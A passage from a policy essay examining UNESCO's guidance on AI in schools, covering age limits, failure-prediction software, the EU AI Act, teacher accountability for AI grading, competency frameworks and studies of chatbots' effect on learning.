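Governments have since taken different approaches. Since October 2025, Italy has required parental consent for children under 14 to use AI. China's Ministry of Education told schools in 2025 that primary pupils should not use open-ended content generation on their own. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents agree. These measures are hard to credit to UNESCO, since Italy, China and the European Parliament each had their own debates about children online. The UN's Deputy Secretary-General was nevertheless generous in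 describing the guidance, which binds no government, as "setting standards" for privacy and age-appropriate use in the United Nations' *Remarks at the 2026 International Day of Education Celebrations, UNESCO* (2026).

A minimum age of 13 is defensible as a precaution for unsupervised use, but a ministry shouldn't treat it as a finding about child development. A chatbot that flatters its users or pretends to be a friend is still a problem for users who are 13 or older.

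### Software that predicts failure

The two UNESCO texts seem to differ most on predictive software. The policy-makers' guidance includes OU Analyse, a system from the Open University in the United Kingdom, among its promising examples. The system analyses the university's records to identify students at risk of failing and shows the predictions to tutors and support staff, who decide what help to offer. The strict requirements in paragraph 104 cover the assessment of abilities as well as the prediction of behaviour. They would therefore apply to OU Analyse, because it judges how well students are doing, even if failing a course is considered an outcome and not a behaviour.

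Suppose a school system with 1,000 pupils adopts a similar program, and that 100 of them would fail without help. The program correctly flags 80 of these. It also flags 10% of the other 900, which makes 90 false alarms. (The numbers are invented, but a real program would face the same arithmetic.) Teachers receive 170 alerts, of which 80 are right:

80 / (80 + 90) ≈ 47%

Whether the prediction is acceptable depends on what the school does with it. If an alert leads to a conversation and some extra tutoring, the 90 false alarms waste a little time. If an alert moves a pupil to a lower track, the school harms more pupils who would have passed than it correctly identifies.

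That suggests how to reconcile the texts. The following conditions, most of them already in UNESCO's own documents, would give "strict requirements" some content:

- The program uses marks, attendance and submitted work, without cameras or emotion detection. The policy-makers' guidance tells governments to stop institutions from using AI for surveillance.
- Teachers, pupils and parents can trace and audit how the school collects and analyses the data.
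- Pupils know what the program records about them and how this could affect their learning and careers.
- An alert leads only to an offer of help. The same guidance advises against making AI the sole means of predicting a student's educational future.
- Pupils can learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and ask a designated member of staff to correct it, as in paragraph 38 of the Recommendation.
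- The school deletes the prediction when the course ends. Neither text sets a deadline, but an old risk score has no obvious use except to prejudice the next teacher.

The school should also find out whether the alerts help. This is hard because a pupil who gets support and passes will look like a false alarm. Comparing similar classes with and without alerts would avoid this problem. OU Analyse serves university students, so good results there would not prove that alerts help twelve-year-olds.

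### The EU's binding rules

The EU's AI Act is an example of strict requirements in law. It bans systems that infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so the blackboard cameras would be illegal in an EU school. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Other educational systems are "high-risk" and are legal only under certain conditions. They include AI that decides on admission, evaluates learning outcomes, assesses what level of education a person should receive, or watches for cheating in tests. Suppliers must manage risks, meet standards for data quality and accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Failure-prediction software would probably count as high-risk if its output steers a pupil's learning. An exemption for minor preparatory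 tasks is unlikely to apply, because it excludes systems that profile individuals.

Under the Act as adopted, the duties for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to delay the duties until 2 December 2027. The ban on emotion detection already applies in EU schools, but on that timetable they must wait another year for the specific rules on prediction. General data protection law applies in the meantime. The Act sets no minimum age for talking to a chatbot.

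The comparison weakens the case for UNESCO's voluntary approach, but only partly. The EU has inspectors, courts and a market that suppliers don't want to lose. Most countries that rely on UNESCO's advice have less of each, and copying the Act's wording would not give them the means to enforce it.

### The ministers' statement of September 2026

UNESCO held its Digital Learning Week in Paris from 8 to 11 September 2026. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO’s 2026 Digital Learning Week to Take Place in Paris* gives the theme as "Facts. Frictions. Frontiers. Education in the Age of AI." At a round table during the week, education ministers and designated representatives of 23 countries adopted a statement on safeguarding education as a common good. Mu Cancan (2026) summarised its eight priorities in *China Education Daily*, citing UNESCO's website.

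The ministers want public-interest conditions for AI in education, including systems that outsiders can audit and data that schools can move elsewhere. They call for digital, media and AI literacy, and for teacher training to come before AI tools are introduced. They want AI to suit children's ages and development, though the summary gives no minimum age, and they want inclusive and multilingual design to be a firm condition. Their other priorities are data governance, a full assessment of costs before adoption, and the capacity to evaluate, monitor and, if necessary, stop using a system.

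The item on data governance covers both data that teachers and pupils provide directly and derived data, which an AI system generates about them. This fills a gap in paragraph 104, which bans the misuse of data "handed over" by the learner. That wording covers an essay a pupil submits but not a score that predicts a 70% chance of failing, though the score may be more damaging.

The items on cost and withdrawal are more practical than most of UNESCO's earlier advice. The ministers count connectivity, equipment, local adaptation, teacher training, exchange-rate risk and the expense of leaving a system. A poorer country that pays for licences in dollars can end up paying more when its currency falls, even if it adds no pupils. If it cannot take its records with it, it has little practical power to stop using a system. The 23 countries are a small minority of UNESCO's members, and their statement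 creates no enforceable duty. But a ministry can require portable data, a right to audit and an exit date in its next contract without waiting for the others.

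## Human oversight, human agency and the competency frameworks

A good contract lets a ministry audit an AI tool and stop using it, but someone must still answer for what the tool does while it is in use. Under the human oversight provisions of UNESCO's Recommendation, states should make sure that a person or an existing legal entity is ethically and legally responsible for each stage of an AI system's life (paragraph 35). People may hand over control in limited contexts because an AI system works better, but that decision and the ultimate responsibility remain theirs (paragraph 36).

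Accountability is narrower and means answering for a particular decision, including giving reasons and correcting mistakes. Paragraph 42 divides accountability among the people and organisations involved according to their role, and paragraph 43 adds audits, traceable systems and protection for whistle-blowers.

Agency is a person's capacity to think, choose and act for themselves. The Recommendation mentions it mostly in passing. Paragraph 2, for example, describes it as something AI could challenge in the long term.

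A pupil who hands in an essay written by a chatbot is responsible for it, and the school can hold them to account. Human oversight and accountability are both in place, even though the pupil has not done any thinking.

### From responsibility to thinking

Miao's documents mainly address that last problem. They build on the clause in paragraph 104 of the education chapter that AI should support learning "without reducing cognitive abilities". In section 4.2 of the 2023 guidance, Miao and Holmes expand this into seven measures for protecting human agency. They worry that people who use generative AI for writing and other creative work will come to depend on it without meaning to, and that their intellectual skills will suffer.

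Miao and Holmes want institutions to tell learners what data the tools collect and how this could affect them. Institutions should also protect learners' own motivation and keep generative AI out of activities where it would replace observation, experiments, discussion or independent reasoning. Learners need enough contact with other people, and with creative work made by people, to avoid becoming dependent on AI. Miao and Holmes also want AI to relieve the pressure of homework and exams, and institutions to consult teachers and learners before adopting a tool widely. Only the seventh measure, not ceding accountability for high-stakes decisions to AI, is directly about responsibility.

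This shift makes sense for schools because a school essay has little value apart from what the pupil learns by writing it, whereas a hospital mostly needs the right diagnosis, whoever or whatever produces it. But agency is much harder to regulate, since a ministry can use a contract to assign liability for errors but not to ensure that pupils keep thinking.

### The two competency frameworks

The competency frameworks of 2024 turn agency into something to teach. The framework for teachers has 15 competencies, in five aspects and three levels.

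| Level | Human-centred mindset | Ethics of AI | AI foundations and applications | AI pedagogy | AI for professional development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Human agency | Ethical principles | Basic techniques and applications | AI-assisted teaching | Lifelong professional learning |
| Deepen | Human accountability | Safe and responsible use | Application skills | Integrating AI and pedagogy | Organisational learning |
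| Create | Social responsibility | Co-creating ethical rules | Creating with AI | Transforming pedagogy with AI | Professional transformation |

The framework for students has 12, in four aspects and three levels.

| Level | Human-centred mindset | Ethics of AI | AI techniques and applications | AI system design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Human agency | Embodied ethics | AI foundations | Problem scoping |
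| Apply | Human accountability | Safe and responsible use | Application skills | Architecture design |
| Create | Citizenship in an AI society | Ethics by design | Creating AI tools | Iteration and feedback loops |

In both frameworks, the human-centred aspect begins with agency. Teachers learn to weigh AI's benefits and risks in their own school, to see how human decisions shape an AI system, and to recognise that relying on AI too much undermines thinking. Students learn that people lead AI and that regulators and institutions can control it. At the second level, teachers study what goes wrong when nobody is accountable for AI in assessment or school management, and how accountability relates to their own rights. Students learn that the makers and providers of AI have legal obligations, and that anyone who uses it to make decisions about people has responsibilities. At the third level,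 which is about society, teachers study commercial manipulation and students study the duties of a critical citizen.

In his 2026 slides, Miao describes the second level as the one all students should master by the end of their schooling, but for teachers it is a goal only for "master teachers", and the first level is the one meant for everyone. A newly qualified teacher could therefore complete the training meant for all teachers without studying human accountability or the legal duties that come with using AI, although their pupils are supposed to learn about both. Countries that adapt the framework should move these two competencies to the first level, since every teacher who uses AI needs them.

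Both frameworks fit well with the Recommendation's clauses on learning about AI. Under paragraph 44, education should enable people to make informed decisions about using AI and protect them from undue influence, which is close to what Miao means by agency. Under paragraph 45, learning about AI's impact should include learning "about, through and for human rights". The students' framework also contains much of the ethics curriculum that states should develop under paragraph 106, and combines technical and humanistic teaching as that paragraph recommends. Half of its competencies concern ethics or the human-centred mindset, and one goal under problem scoping is to judge when not to use AI.

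Lacking the prerequisite skills in paragraph 102 is a bigger obstacle than lacking computers. Some of the early lessons work without computers, but a pupil who struggles to read or do arithmetic will make little progress in data modelling. The frameworks describe what pupils should eventually learn about AI and leave reading and arithmetic to the rest of the curriculum.

### Six principles out of ten

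The first level of the students' ethics aspect has six principles. They cover only five of the Recommendation's ten, because the framework splits proportionality and doing no harm, which the Recommendation treats as one principle, into two.

| The Recommendation | Students' six principles | Elsewhere in the students' framework |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality and doing no harm | Do no harm; proportionality | Problem scoping |
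| Safety and security | None | Safe and responsible use |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Non-discrimination | |
| Sustainability | Sustainability | |
| Privacy and data protection | None | Safe and responsible use |
| Human oversight and determination | Human determination | Human agency |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | |
| Responsibility and accountability | None | Human accountability |
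| Awareness and literacy | None | The framework as a whole |
| Adaptive governance with many stakeholders | None | Citizenship; ethics by design |

Most of the missing principles reappear at a later stage, which is a reasonable way to build a curriculum. But privacy shouldn't wait, because children start giving personal information to chatbots well before they reach the second level. The curriculum also drops "oversight" from the name of the Recommendation's sixth principle but keeps "determination". This fits what students learn, which is mainly about people deciding for themselves and less about the public bodies that should supervise AI on their behalf.

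### Signing off a machine's mark

Suppose a teacher has 120 essays to grade and an automatic grader proposes a mark for each. The school requires the teacher to approve every mark. Reading the essays properly would take 20 hours, at ten minutes each, but the school bought the grader to save time and allows four hours.

That leaves two minutes per essay, in which the teacher can do little except accept the mark on the screen. Oversight still exists formally, because the supplier is responsible for the software, the school for choosing it and the teacher for the marks, and a pupil who wants to complain knows whom to ask. But if the pupil asks for reasons, the teacher may have to read the essay properly for the first time.

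The teacher would do better to spend the same four hours on a sample. The teacher could pick 20 essays at random and mark them before looking at the grader's proposed marks, which would take three hours and 20 minutes. If the two sets of marks often differ, the teacher should reject the grader's marks and ask the school for more time. If they agree, the remaining 40 minutes can go to pupils who question their results. No person would have checked the marks on the other 100 essays, which is tolerable for practice essays but not for an exam that decides who goes to university. Under paragraph 26, people should make the final determination when a decision is difficult to reverse.

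A single teacher will also miss some errors, however carefully they read. If the grader marks pupils who write in their second language slightly too low, a teacher with five such pupils will not be able to tell, but a ministry comparing thousands of marks could. This example illustrates why paragraph 35 extends oversight beyond individuals to "inclusive public oversight".

The teacher is still in an uncomfortable position. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person closest to an automated system can be blamed for its failure, even if they had little control. The teacher in the example can't change the grader, inspect its training data or cancel the contract. Requiring the teacher's signature may therefore protect the supplier and the school more than the pupil.

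Miao replies that competent teachers are only one condition for using AI well, and that nobody should hold teachers accountable for creating conditions outside their duties. His slides list some of the obstacles: teachers have more pressing work, lack guidance and support, and often have equipment too old to run AI. Governments and schools should deal with these problems.

This answers only part of the objection. It frees the teacher from blame for a bad internet connection or an untested grader, but approving marks is one of a teacher's duties, and the slides describe teachers as "accountable designers" of teaching with AI. Paragraph 42 is more useful here because it ties responsibility to each party's role. A school could apply it by holding teachers accountable only for decisions they had the time, information and authority to change. Teachers would also need to be able to report a faulty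 grader without risking their jobs, as the whistle-blower clause in paragraph 43 implies.

### Do learners lose skills?

The clause on cognitive abilities is ambiguous. Children usually become more capable as they grow, so an AI tool would rarely "reduce" their abilities in the literal sense. It is more useful to read "reduce" as leaving children less capable than they would have been without the tool, and checking that requires a control group.

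Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran such an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They assigned whole classes to practise mathematics with textbooks and notes only, with a GPT-4 chatbot that resembled ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that used teachers' advice to give hints and withhold answers. The pupils then took an exam without help.

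Pupils using the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Those using the tutoring version did 127% better in practice, and their exam results did not differ significantly from the control group's. Many pupils had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers and did not realise they had learned less.

This supports the worry behind section 4.2 but limits it. Pupils can practise with AI without falling behind if the tool makes them do the work. But the tutoring version did not improve their exam results, so a ministry should not take better homework as evidence of learning. The experiment covered one subject over four sessions, which is too short a time to tell whether the damage lasts.

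Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among adults. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, and it averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to score better than those who let it do the work. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better scores may partly reflect other differences between them. Both researchers did this work at Anthropic, an AI company with no obvious interest in finding that assistants hinder learning.

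Neither study shows which skills schools should preserve. Few people mind that calculators have made long division rarer, and the same may be true of some of today's writing exercises. Paragraph 104 doesn't distinguish between abilities that matter and those people can safely give up, so curriculum authorities will have to decide which are which.

### A view of AI from 2023

In 2023, Miao and Holmes also argued that human agency needs protecting because generative AI doesn't understand the objects and social relations behind its words, and therefore cannot produce new ideas or solutions to real-world problems. Many people thought so at the time, but the claim about new ideas is now wrong.

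*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023), published in *Nature* three months after the guidance, provided an early counterexample. It described FunSearch, a system in which a language model wrote short programs, the results were scored automatically, and the best programs went back to the model to improve. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The largest set known before had 496. By late 2026, AI models had solved many more open problems in mathematics, some of them famous. These systems have produced new knowledge, though philosophers can still debate whether they understand mathematics.

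Schools therefore can't justify teaching pupils to think by saying that only people can discover anything new. The other arguments for agency don't need that premise. Pupils learn by practising, however good the machine is. Better models may make the problem worse. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish experiment was right only about half the time, which gave pupils a reason to check its answers. People also need some knowledge of a subject to decide when to trust an AI system, especially in fields such as history, where no computer can verify an argument line by line. People also keep the responsibility described in paragraph 36 even if the system is better at the task.

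In his 2026 slides, Miao gives other reasons for caution: AI lacks safe underlying models, specialised educational tools, skilled users and agreed social rules. These claims are about whether schools are ready for AI, so AI's progress in mathematics does not refute them. But technical teaching under the students' framework starts with what AI is and is not, and teachers who learned the 2023 answer to that question will need a new one.

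### Fifty countries

In May 2026, Miao reported that over 50 countries were developing or completing national AI competency frameworks, up from seven. UNESCO's seminars had trained more than 1,500 policy-makers from around 130 countries, an average of about 12 per country. Most of the seminars on his list lasted two days.

The growth is probably real, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. The seven appear to come from a 2022 UNESCO count of countries that already had AI frameworks or training programmes for teachers, whereas the 50 include countries still working on a draft. Cambodia, one of the slides' three national examples, had only started developing its framework, with UNESCO's support and international funding.

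China's case is different because the frameworks that the slides link to come from a single province, Guangdong, and because the country had AI in its school curriculum before UNESCO published its competency frameworks in 2024. China's standard for upper secondary schools includes an elective module on the foundations of AI, and its 2022 standard for younger pupils includes one on AI and society. UNESCO's frameworks may have influenced Guangdong's, but China would have taught children about AI without them.

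Egypt is the clearest example of a country that has finished its framework. Miao's slides date its endorsement of a national framework for teachers to 14 October 2025 and link to a report on TechAfrica News. That date comes from the report's web address, so the endorsement may be slightly earlier. The report's headline presents the framework as joint work with UNESCO, which makes the report useful confirmation of an announcement but weak evidence of anything more. An endorsement commits a ministry to a description of what teachers should know, but it doesn't guarantee the courses, the time to attend them or the useful tools that teachers then need.

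Miao also presented a survey of 1,178 higher-education teachers in 68 countries about a university version of the teachers' framework, which adds AI for research as a sixth aspect. Support was 97% for ethical principles and for safe and responsible use, 94.2% for human accountability and 92% for human agency. The lowest figure for any competency was 80.1%, for using AI to transform one's own profession.

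The slides omit the question behind these percentages and how the respondents were chosen. The figures most likely show how many respondents considered each competency relevant. Teachers who fill in a UNESCO survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and almost anyone would approve of ethical principles. The ranking is more informative than the totals because it suggests that university teachers care more about using AI safely than about reinventing their work with it.

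None of these figures measure what teachers can do. The grading criteria for all five competencies, including human accountability, are still "to be defined" in Miao's outline for testing teachers at the second level. That may be deliberate, since countries are supposed to adapt the tests to local conditions. Until they do, a ministry can count the teachers who have taken a course, but it can't tell whether those teachers would notice a wrong mark from an AI essay grader.
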